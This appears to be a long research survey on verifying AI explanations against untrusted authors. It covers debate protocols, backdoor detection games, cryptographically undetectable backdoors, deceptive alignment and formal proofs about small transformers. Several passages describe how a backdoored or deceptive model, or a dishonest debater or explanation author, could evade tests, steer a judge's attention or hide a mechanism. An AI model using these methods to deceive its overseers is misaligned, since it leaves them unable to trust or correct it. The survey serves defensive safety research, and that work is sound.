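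They don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that the quick test is sound. The honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. An honest argument could take some 30 steps to lay out less than half of it, and one mistake could ruin it. The judge sees one debater who thinks there is probably no error and another who thinks there probably is. Any step the judge checks is correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

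Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is NP with a checker who may also use random numbers. A debate between realistic debaters may therefore settle little more than a written certificate would. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge. Perhaps nobody can do this for an explanation of a large network.

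### Letting the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the critic find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice picks one, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. This repeats until the claim is small enough for a human to judge directly. Alice's reward is proportional to how wrong Bob's probabilities turn out to be, but she earns it only if she correctly said whether they were too high or too low. The rewards grow each round, so Bob can't profit by misleading the judge early and correcting himself later.

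Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same again, he is off by about one percentage point. Alice earns almost nothing because she can't point to a mistake in Bob's estimates.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If a claim depends on whether most studies support it, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If it depends on 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 1,000.

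A dishonest Alice can't win on average, but an honest Alice also loses if her only argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections because no rule of this kind could distinguish an honest Alice with only an unstable argument from a dishonest one.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. With ρ = 4 and five rounds of subclaims, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if each assumption fails on no more than about two questions in a million. Bob may also need more computation than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the right answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. Bob must also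 have access to Alice's abilities and aim to beat her, but if a suspect AI wrote the explanation, a critic with the same abilities may well be a copy of that AI.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects the definition, thanks to three researchers who had joined as authors.

The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, then designed a simpler debate. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice breaks down her claim and states which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random to examine. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, but at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts must then be wrong, so Bob has a probability of at least 1/4 of catching one without knowing which papers are bad. If she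 says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper could overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50.

This protocol works for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. The number of debates needed depends on ρ and on the number of rounds, *d*, because one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of exposing the claim. By comparison, breaking each claim into 99 subclaims over five rounds would produce 9.5 billion small claims to check one by one. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only to get verdicts.

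A debate that reaches the right verdict may still mislead the judge about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that a debater can usually choose among many true arguments that would win. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts the probabilities it reports by too little to affect the outcome, which gives the judge information about something unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Comparing reports across rounds limits this method but not all others. An explanation's author who wants to hide a mechanism could similarly win each debate honestly while steering the overseer's attention away from it.

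### Claims with no room for exceptions

Debate works best for claims that can still hold despite a few errors. Suppose an author says that a circuit matches a network on 99.9% of inputs, and the overseer needs it to match on at least 99%. If the true figure is below 99%, at least one in 111 of the inputs that the author counts as matches is a mismatch. About 500 random tests of those inputs would have a 99% chance of finding one, so debate would be necessary only if a single test were hard to judge.

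The claim that the circuit matches the network on every input is maximally unstable, because one exception makes it false. With 30 binary input variables, ρ is 2³⁰, or about a billion. The debate of Li and colleagues would then save no work over running the network on every input, and their lower bound means that no other protocol that learns about the network only by running it could save work either. To do better, a checker has to use the weights.

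An overseer can therefore check the 99% claim with little computation, but checking the global claim in general takes an enormous amount. The 99% claim stays true even if a backdoor that responds to one input in a billion makes the global claim false.

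## What theory says about backdoors that an explanation can miss

An explanation can hide a backdoor in three ways. It can be right about ordinary inputs but not cover rare ones. It can be true but too coarse to distinguish a model's normal mechanism from another that gives the same output. Or its author can deliver it as a program for people to run, and that program can contain the flaw.

### Rare triggers

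If one input in a billion is a trigger, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including one. An overseer would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance. Average scores don't help much either, because getting every trigger wrong lowers an explanation's score by only a billionth, far less than the errors researchers usually accept.

Tests that find no bad behaviour also reveal little about how rare it is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, the average over *n* samples is almost always 0, whether the true frequency is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. In a model that receives a billion inputs a day, a behaviour with the first frequency would occur about every ten days, and one with the second about once in 270 million years. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*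 (2026) observes that wide use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. An attacker who knows the trigger can also cause the behaviour deliberately, however rare it is in ordinary use.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do better than random testing by using a model's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples to find the catastrophe. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸.

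The saving depends on the conditions being independent, and a backdoor could link them. Suppose a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs sets off all three conditions. The true probability of catastrophe is then about a billion times the estimate, but each condition is only 0.1% more frequent. An untrusted author who claims the conditions are independent has to give the overseer some reason to believe it.

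### True but too coarse

Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime is to pick a smaller number *a* and check whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

One correct explanation covers both primes and Carmichael numbers. A number *n* passes for every *a* if it has no repeated prime factor and if, for each prime factor *p*, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. For the prime 7, this means only that 6 divides 6. For 561, it means that 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The explanation is true of every number that passes, but it does not help anyone tell a prime from a Carmichael number.

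ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a danger in AI systems that choose actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show. A model might favour a plan because it predicts that the cameras will show happy people. That explanation is true whether the plan makes people happy or feeds the cameras a fake picture. Tampering may be rare among ordinary plans, but a search for plans with good-looking results could select for it. The paper compares this to searching for numbers that pass Fermat's test and also have some property rare among primes. The search may turn up Carmichael numbers, which pass the test but are not prime.

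An overseer therefore needs more than a correct general explanation of the behaviour. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* separates finding an explanation that is specific enough from checking whether a particular instance of the behaviour happened because of it.

The second task may sometimes be infeasible. There are quick tests that reject Carmichael numbers, but people used Fermat's test for many years before anyone found them, and it doesn't obviously lead to them. ARC argues that if no efficient method can tell two mechanisms apart, understanding the model won't reveal which of them produced a given output. The essay's author knew of no clear example of this, but saw only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and enough to rule out tampering. According to a 2026 account by one of its staff, ARC still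 had no mathematically well-defined conjecture on the question and had mostly set it aside.

### Explanations that people run

An author might explain a model by supplying a simpler program that supposedly does the same thing. A flaw in that program leaves a gap in the overseer's knowledge. If the overseer also uses the program to make decisions or to monitor the original model, anyone who planted the flaw gains some control over the result.

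*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model classifies 90% of randomly chosen returns correctly. But the seller knows how to get any fraudulent return approved with a tiny change, such as writing "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street", and charges tax evaders for the service. Testing the model's accuracy would not expose this.

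Sometimes the buyer can remove the effect of a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n*, so results wrap round to 0 after *n* − 1. Suppose also that it gets a random 15% of inputs wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the buyer picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so the buyer can repeat the process with new values of *u* and take the majority answer.

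This fails if an attacker chooses the errors. A program could get every addition with one particular total wrong and still get all but 1/*n* of additions right. The user's last step always has the same total as the original sum, so choosing a different *u* would not help.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a related method does withstand chosen errors when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. The user picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, runs the program on both, and extrapolates to that input. Repeating this and taking the median gives a safe answer, because each point on its own is uniformly random and so rarely hits a corrupted input. The number of runs doesn't grow with the number of input variables, although the effect of small errors in the program can. The user must know in advance what kind of rule the correct answers follow,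 and an overseer would not know this for most of what a language model does.

### The backdoor defence game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies rare triggers as a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender gets one input and has to flag it if it is a trigger, as a monitor would while a model is in use. The defender does not have to decide whether the model contains a backdoor, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient inspection of the weights.

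The game uses a class *F* of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all the networks with a given architecture. It has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function *f* from *F*.
2. A referee draws the trigger *x*\* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, but may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
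4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either *f* with a new random input, or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender must accept the first pair and reject the second.

The defender sees the complete description of the function, can run it on as many random inputs as time allows, and knows ε. But the defender gets only one of the two functions, so comparing them is impossible. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

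Real attackers choose their own triggers, whereas the trigger in this game is random. Defence is possible only because of that randomness. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two equally ordinary functions that disagree on one input and call either of them the original, and no defender could do better than guess. The positive results therefore don't cover attackers who choose their triggers. The negative results still apply to them, because more freedom cannot make an attacker weaker.

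Goldwasser and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumptions. Their attacker may choose the input, but the correct answers come from nature, and the defender knows roughly what form they take.

### When defence is possible in principle

How well a defender with unlimited computing power can do depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of *F*, which is the size *d* of the largest set of inputs that functions in *F* can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*" can give any single number either answer, but none of them answers 1 for 3 and 0 for 7. No rule can answer 1 for the smaller number and 0 for the larger in any other pair either, so the VC dimension is 1. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

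Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. If the backdoor affects more inputs than that allows, the attacker can use *d* inputs that functions in *F* can label in every possible way. Changing the answer on one of these inputs gives another function in *F* that is no more unusual than the original. If ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, the attacker has to pick an unusual function, which the defender can exploit.

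To do this, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function they received, and uses a learning method to predict from these examples what the answer on the suspect input should be. They repeat this many times with new examples and reject the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

Suppose *d* is 10 and the backdoor changes the answer on one input in 100,000. The defender uses 20,000 examples for each vote:

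- The chance that a vote's examples include any input on which the two functions disagree is at most 20%.
- If they include none, the examples are exactly what the original function would have produced, and the learning method predicts its answer on a random input with an error rate of at most 10/20,001, or about 0.05%.
- With 2,000 votes, it is very unlikely that contaminated examples affect even a quarter of them.

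Overall, the defender wins more than 99.8% of games. Using many more examples per vote would make each prediction more accurate but contamination more likely.

In general, this method wins with a probability above 1 − 15*d*ε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2 when that bound is at least one half. A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing but easier to catch with this method, because the retrained functions are less likely to have been trained on it.

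For large networks, the guarantee is useful only if the backdoor affects extremely few inputs. Suppose a class of networks has a VC dimension of 100 million. If the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the formula guarantees no better than guessing, and no defender can be sure of winning more than 95% of games. If it affects one input in a trillion, the defender again wins more than 99.8% of games, but each vote needs about 200 billion examples. Actual networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC dimension would suggest, and ARC notes that the defence would benefit from this too.

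The defender can also avoid retraining. Christiano and colleagues show that it works almost as well to draw one function at random from those close to the suspect function and compare the two functions' answers. They think approximations to this method could take less compute in practice by starting from the suspect network's weights.

### When the defender has limited time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but the defender can use a faster one if the class is efficiently learnable. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time method can take random labelled examples and, with high probability, produce a function that is nearly always right. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class can be defended in polynomial time if ε is small enough.

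Some classes of functions are efficient to defend but not to learn. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a class of functions with random answers, in which any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs. Nobody can learn these functions efficiently, but the attacker can't find a second function close to the first, so the defender can accept everything. The proof assumes that all programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and they had not found a natural class with the same property.

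Decision trees, the kind of model that Simas analysed, come closer if they are small. If each question tests one input bit and all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes *k* questions to reach receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs. The defender runs the tree once on the suspect input and rejects that input if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example, any leaf at depth 17 or more receives fewer than one input in 100,000, so a random input has less than a 1% chance of reaching any of these leaves. If the trigger reached a leaf at depth 16 or less in both the original tree and the backdoored one, the two leaves would share at least 2⁻³² of all inputs, or about one in 4.3 billion, and the trees would disagree on all of them. If the backdoor is rarer than that, the trigger must reach a deeper leaf in at least one of the trees. Because the referee chose the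 trigger at random, it rarely reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree, so the deeper leaf is nearly always in the backdoored one. The defender wins at least 99% of games without collecting any examples, whereas any method for learning the tree would need many.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. Ideally, an explanation of a network would allow a similar defence. But checking each part separately for unusual activity may not be enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that responds to exactly one input, yet at every gate, each possible combination of signals occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so nothing unusual happens at any single gate. The rare event becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, so an accurate description of each gate could still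 miss the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence against backdoors in general programs is impossible under cryptographic assumptions. They represent programs as Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates and are about as expressive as neural networks. These are different from the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. An attacker can then add a backdoor that changes the answer on a single input, and no polynomial-time defender can detect it noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

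A defender with unlimited time would win this game easily because the backdoor is so rare, and so would a defender who had the attacker's secret key. So an explanation that exposes the backdoor exists, and the attacker could write it but has no reason to. An overseer who is given an explanation without the key may be unable to tell that anything is missing.

### Backdoors that come from training data

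The impossibility result assumes that the attacker can write the function directly, but many attackers can only tamper with training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this limits the backdoors they can plant. If the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of training examples, the training process has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can recover the rule by running the same process, and a rule that is too hard to learn cannot get into the model this way.

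The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness used in training, or choose the training inputs using a secret key. The defender also needs representative examples of triggers, which Kaneko calls the only remaining barrier. Finding those examples is most of the problem for an overseer checking an explanation, because an overseer who already has them knows that the explanation left something out. The result is more useful after an incident, when the overseer has examples and wants to find the rest of the rule.

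### Models that behave well only in training

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of being in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods improve average behaviour well but give no good guarantees about the worst case. In the analogy, the original function is a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input that reveals that training is over.

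The analogy at first seems to favour the defender. If developers train on roughly as many examples as the model has parameters, training would probably expose and remove any misbehaviour that occurs on more than about one training input in *d*. A deceptive model that survives training would therefore have to misbehave more rarely than that, and in the game, retraining and voting works against backdoors that rare.

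But it works there because the trigger is random, so new random examples are unlikely to include the trigger or anything else that the backdoor changes. A deceptive model's trigger, however, depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Retraining is also a poor remedy if training made the model deceptive, since the new models could be deceptive in the same way and vote with the old one. ARC has the same worry about other methods that favour "normal" functions, because a general strategy of pursuing a goal and hiding it might count as normal.

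Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a mechanism as precise as the cryptographic backdoor, but it could still produce one that is very hard to understand, as most of what networks learn already is. But developers can observe the whole training process, whereas the defender in the game sees only the finished function. That extra information might serve the same purpose as the attacker's key, and ARC now plans to build its explanations while the model trains.

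Christiano and colleagues think mechanistic defences are more likely to carry over. A monitor that recognised the mechanism by which a model concludes that training is over would not need the trigger to be random, only for that mechanism to be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. They had few examples of such defences. The one for decision trees relies on a leaf's depth giving the share of inputs that reach it, and nobody has found an equally convenient property in a language model.

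## Formal proofs built from an explanation

A proof can cover every input, including rare triggers that tests can miss, and a reader who can check the proof does not need to trust its author. In 1998 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extended the idea to AI systems far more capable than people.

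In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI first discovers how to do a task, usually by training a neural network. People, with AI help, write a specification that states exactly what the finished program must and must not do. Interpretability tools then extract the algorithm the network has learned, and an AI rewrites it as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets the specification. They expected the finished program not to be a neural network, because the inside of a language model looked far too messy to verify.

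The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be very short. For example, Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a 300-line checker whose running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Finding a proof means searching through exponentially many strings of symbols, so the plan depended on AI becoming much better at finding proofs, which it since has.

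Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may find. That is correct, but the shortest proof may be little more than a list of every case. An explanation of the network is useful here only if it leads to a much shorter proof.

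### Stating the right property

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that won't run without a proof of safety. Someone would have to define which DNA sequences are safe, and that depends on what they do inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois managed to simulate 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind only move the problem, because someone then has to show that the model of the world is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked out directly which harms to worry about and whether they could happen. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify. They suggest starting with easier requirements, such as preventing anyone without valid credentials from getting into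 a computer.

The specification is also the best place for an untrusted author to cheat. An AI that helps write it can leave out one case and then give a valid proof of everything else.

Claims about how a network turns inputs into outputs avoid part of this objection, because they concern only numbers and need no model of the world. Someone still has to specify which outputs are correct, but that is easy for arithmetic, and researchers have started there.

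### A proof about finding the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read a list of whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The main experiments used lists of four numbers, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each model had one attention head and no MLPs. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy across all possible inputs.

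The head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form "this model is right on at least a fraction *b* of all inputs". Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any model of this type, never gives a number above that model's true accuracy. The second is a record of the calculation for one particular model. Nearly all of the proof's length is in the second part, so they measured length by counting arithmetic operations. A checker who accepts the general argument can repeat the calculation without trusting the author's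 claims about the model.

At one extreme, the calculation always returns 0, which is valid for every model but useless. At the other, it runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion operations.

The first large saving comes from how attention works. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each number. Roughly speaking, if the model is right on 10, 10, 50, 30 and on 20, 20, 50, 30, it must also be right on 10, 20, 50, 30, because a mixture of 10 and 20 cannot pull the output further from 50 than the worse of the two can alone. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number (where the model gives its answer) and one other. Gross and colleagues also assumed the least favourable order. This proof is about four million times shorter than running every input, and it guarantees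 95.3% accuracy on average.

An even shorter proof uses what the head learned. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter, so the proof assumes that each one interferes as much as the worst of them. It also counts the model as wrong whenever the second-largest number is too close to the largest, and the guaranteed accuracy falls to 70.2%.

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with one score for each pairing of the last number with a number it might attend to. In the table's strongest pattern, larger numbers score higher whatever the last number is. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so Gross and colleagues could replace the table with the pattern and a limit on the remaining error.

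| What the calculation does | Operations (approximate) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks inputs with at most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats all much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also reduces the attention scores to their main patterns | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also limits the remaining error without multiplying out the matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |
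| Returns 0 | almost none | 0% |

The last two calculations save little or nothing on models this small, but their attention steps would grow more slowly on larger ones.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shorter kind. Some variants differ only in how carefully they handle worst cases. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The two effects always cancel, but computing each part's worst case separately and adding the results gives −20, because this treats the same number as odd for one part and even for the other. The researchers reduced this error by moving the average effect of one part into the other before computing worst cases. Without that step, the 70.2% guarantee would have been 34.9%, for a proof of about the same length.

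The approach also worked for longer inputs. With 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and running the model on all of them would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proof based on three different values took under two minutes and guaranteed an average of 88.4%.

### What such a proof certifies

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation, however its author found it. But the theorem is about the model's accuracy, not its mechanism, so a proof can succeed without explaining the mechanism. Running the model on every input, for example, proves the best possible bound. Even the 95.3% proof relies mostly on how attention works in any model of this design, and doesn't use the discovery that this head prefers larger numbers. An overseer who wants the proof to test an explanation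 therefore has to limit the proof's length, so that the author cannot reach a good bound without using the explanation.

Under such a limit, the bound is some evidence about the explanation. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues got higher bounds for models whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern. But across all the strategies, the proofs that used more of the explanation gave lower bounds, because each simplification ignores part of what the model does. An untrusted author could also attach a false explanation to a valid proof, so the overseer should believe only the parts of the explanation that the calculation uses.

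The 95.3% guarantee leaves almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncovered, which is more than enough to contain a backdoor. For the covered inputs, the calculation proves which groups the model always gets right, without even rare exceptions. An overseer could run the model on the uncovered inputs when each input has four numbers, but with 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁵ left to run.

An overseer would also want a stricter version of these proofs. Gross and colleagues wrote the general arguments for human readers, some only as sketches, and left the small differences between exact arithmetic and a computer's rounded arithmetic for later work. A 300-line checker therefore could not yet replace a careful mathematician in checking the proofs.

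### Small errors that add up

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. When Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix in one of their models, what remained looked like random noise. It changed the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85, which is small given that raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score.

To avoid multiplying the matrices, one version of the proof limits this error by treating each matrix separately. A standard method gave a limit of 2,732, and a better one derived for the proof gave 97. An error of 97 could still cancel out a difference of 13 between two numbers, so the guarantee drops to 31.6% in this version.

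The true error is small because the noise in one matrix mostly doesn't line up with the noise in the next. A proof cannot rely on this unless its author can show why it happens. If 100 independent errors are each either +1 or −1, their total is usually within about 20 of zero, but someone who knows only their sizes must allow for 100. The problem can be much worse for products than for sums, and language models have many layers through which errors can grow. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors stay small. If so, even someone who understands a large model well may be unable to prove much about it. ARC, which funded this work, is pursuing an alternative that replaces the proof with a best estimate.

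The researchers also failed to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from their proofs. But in a follow-up on a different task, attempts at a proof exposed a gap in an explanation.

### Testing rival explanations

There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one after another always has the same result as a single reordering. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. Several teams have trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two members of a group and output their combination.

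Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network represents each member of the group as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into a member. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and disagreed. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a set of possible answers, such as all the reorderings that move object 2 to position 4. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the answer is in the set. Otherwise, the neuron makes the network more confident that the answer is outside the set.

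Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described single neurons correctly but not explained how the neurons work together. The matrices in the first account rearrange a small set of points. For reorderings of five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each neuron handles one pair of points, and when the network sums over all the pairs, its score for a candidate answer depends only on how the candidate relates to the right answer. The network therefore handles all 14,400 pairs of inputs in the same way.

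Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on accuracy:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It works out how far the right answer leads every wrong answer in the idealised network. Because all the inputs work alike, one run is enough.
3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
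4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must get these right.

The bound can never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A false explanation produces an idealised network unlike the real one, so the limit in the third step becomes large and the bound drops. This makes the check suitable for an overseer who doesn't trust the explanation's author, since lying can only lower the score.

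Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the reorderings of five objects. Nearly all the networks were perfectly accurate, but the program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45 of them and gave a lower bound of 0% for about half. On examining the failures, the team found that 45 networks did not match the researchers' explanation. In some, for example, a quantity that should have been the same for every pair of points varied. Leaving out all 45 raised the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%.

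Neither of the earlier explanations produced a useful bound. A program based on Stander and colleagues' account returned 0% for every network. The account could still be true, and its description of single neurons held in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined. But it omits how strongly a neuron responds when the answer is outside its set, and the program has to assume the worst about anything omitted. Wu and colleagues add that they may have assumed worse than necessary, because turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement. An overseer who sees a bound of 0% should ask the author for more detail before concluding that the explanation is wrong.

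Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that that account could not fit, and the results were in the same direction as before, so in this case the proof was a stricter check than the interventions.

The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for running all 14,400 inputs. This threefold speedup is modest for an explanation that took three teams to work out, though the advantage should grow in proportion to the size of the group.

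### Circuits with guarantees over a region

Gross's and Wu's teams had to design new proofs for each task. General-purpose programs called neural-network verifiers can automate some of this work. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces such an output. The region may contain infinitely many inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph.

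In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan apply verifiers to circuits. They use a verifier to prove that a circuit's outputs stay within a fixed amount of the full network's for every input in the region. To find a circuit, they remove parts one at a time, as usual, but keep each removal only if the verifier can still prove this. For comparison, they run the same search but check sampled inputs instead of requiring a proof.

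The experiments used small image-recognition networks that are standard in verification research. The parts were single neurons for the handwritten digits, and for the others they were filters, which are pattern detectors that the network applies across the whole image.

| Images | Parts in sampled circuit | Parts in proved circuit | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Time to find a proved circuit |
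|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Airport runways | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits match the network across the region by construction, while most of the sampled circuits stop matching it somewhere in the region. The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, which took less than a second each to find.

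A circuit's output also depends on what replaces the parts outside it. Researchers often set those parts to zero or to their average values. Hadad and colleagues instead proved that the circuit matches the network on the chosen images for every value those parts could take as the input varies across the region. Depending on the images, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages met this standard.

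Their work also shows a way to pad a circuit with useless parts. Suppose a circuit has three parts, one that computes the right answer and two whose effects cancel. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, so all three look necessary even though the first works alone. An author could use such pairs to make a simple mechanism look complicated. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, requiring both kinds of guarantee prevents this, because adding parts to a valid circuit then never breaks it. If the first part works alone, it must also work with either of the other two, so removing parts one at a time will reveal the useless ones.

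These guarantees are stronger than a high score on test images, because a circuit that has one cannot omit a backdoor that changes the output by more than the permitted amount anywhere in the region. But the region covers only small changes to chosen images. A sticker on a traffic sign changes some pixels far more than that, so the circuit could still omit the mechanism that responds to the sticker. Current verifiers also cannot handle the largest models.

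## Heuristic explanations and whether they can be found

Gross and colleagues' proofs guaranteed much less accuracy when they had to allow for the worst way small errors could add up. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* takes this as a sign that proofs about large networks are an unworkable long-term goal. A proof has to account for every interaction between a network's parts, including the many that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

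Mathematicians have the same difficulty when they try to prove that something has no pattern. They expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 because nobody knows of anything that would favour one digit over another, but they considered a proof out of reach when ARC was writing.

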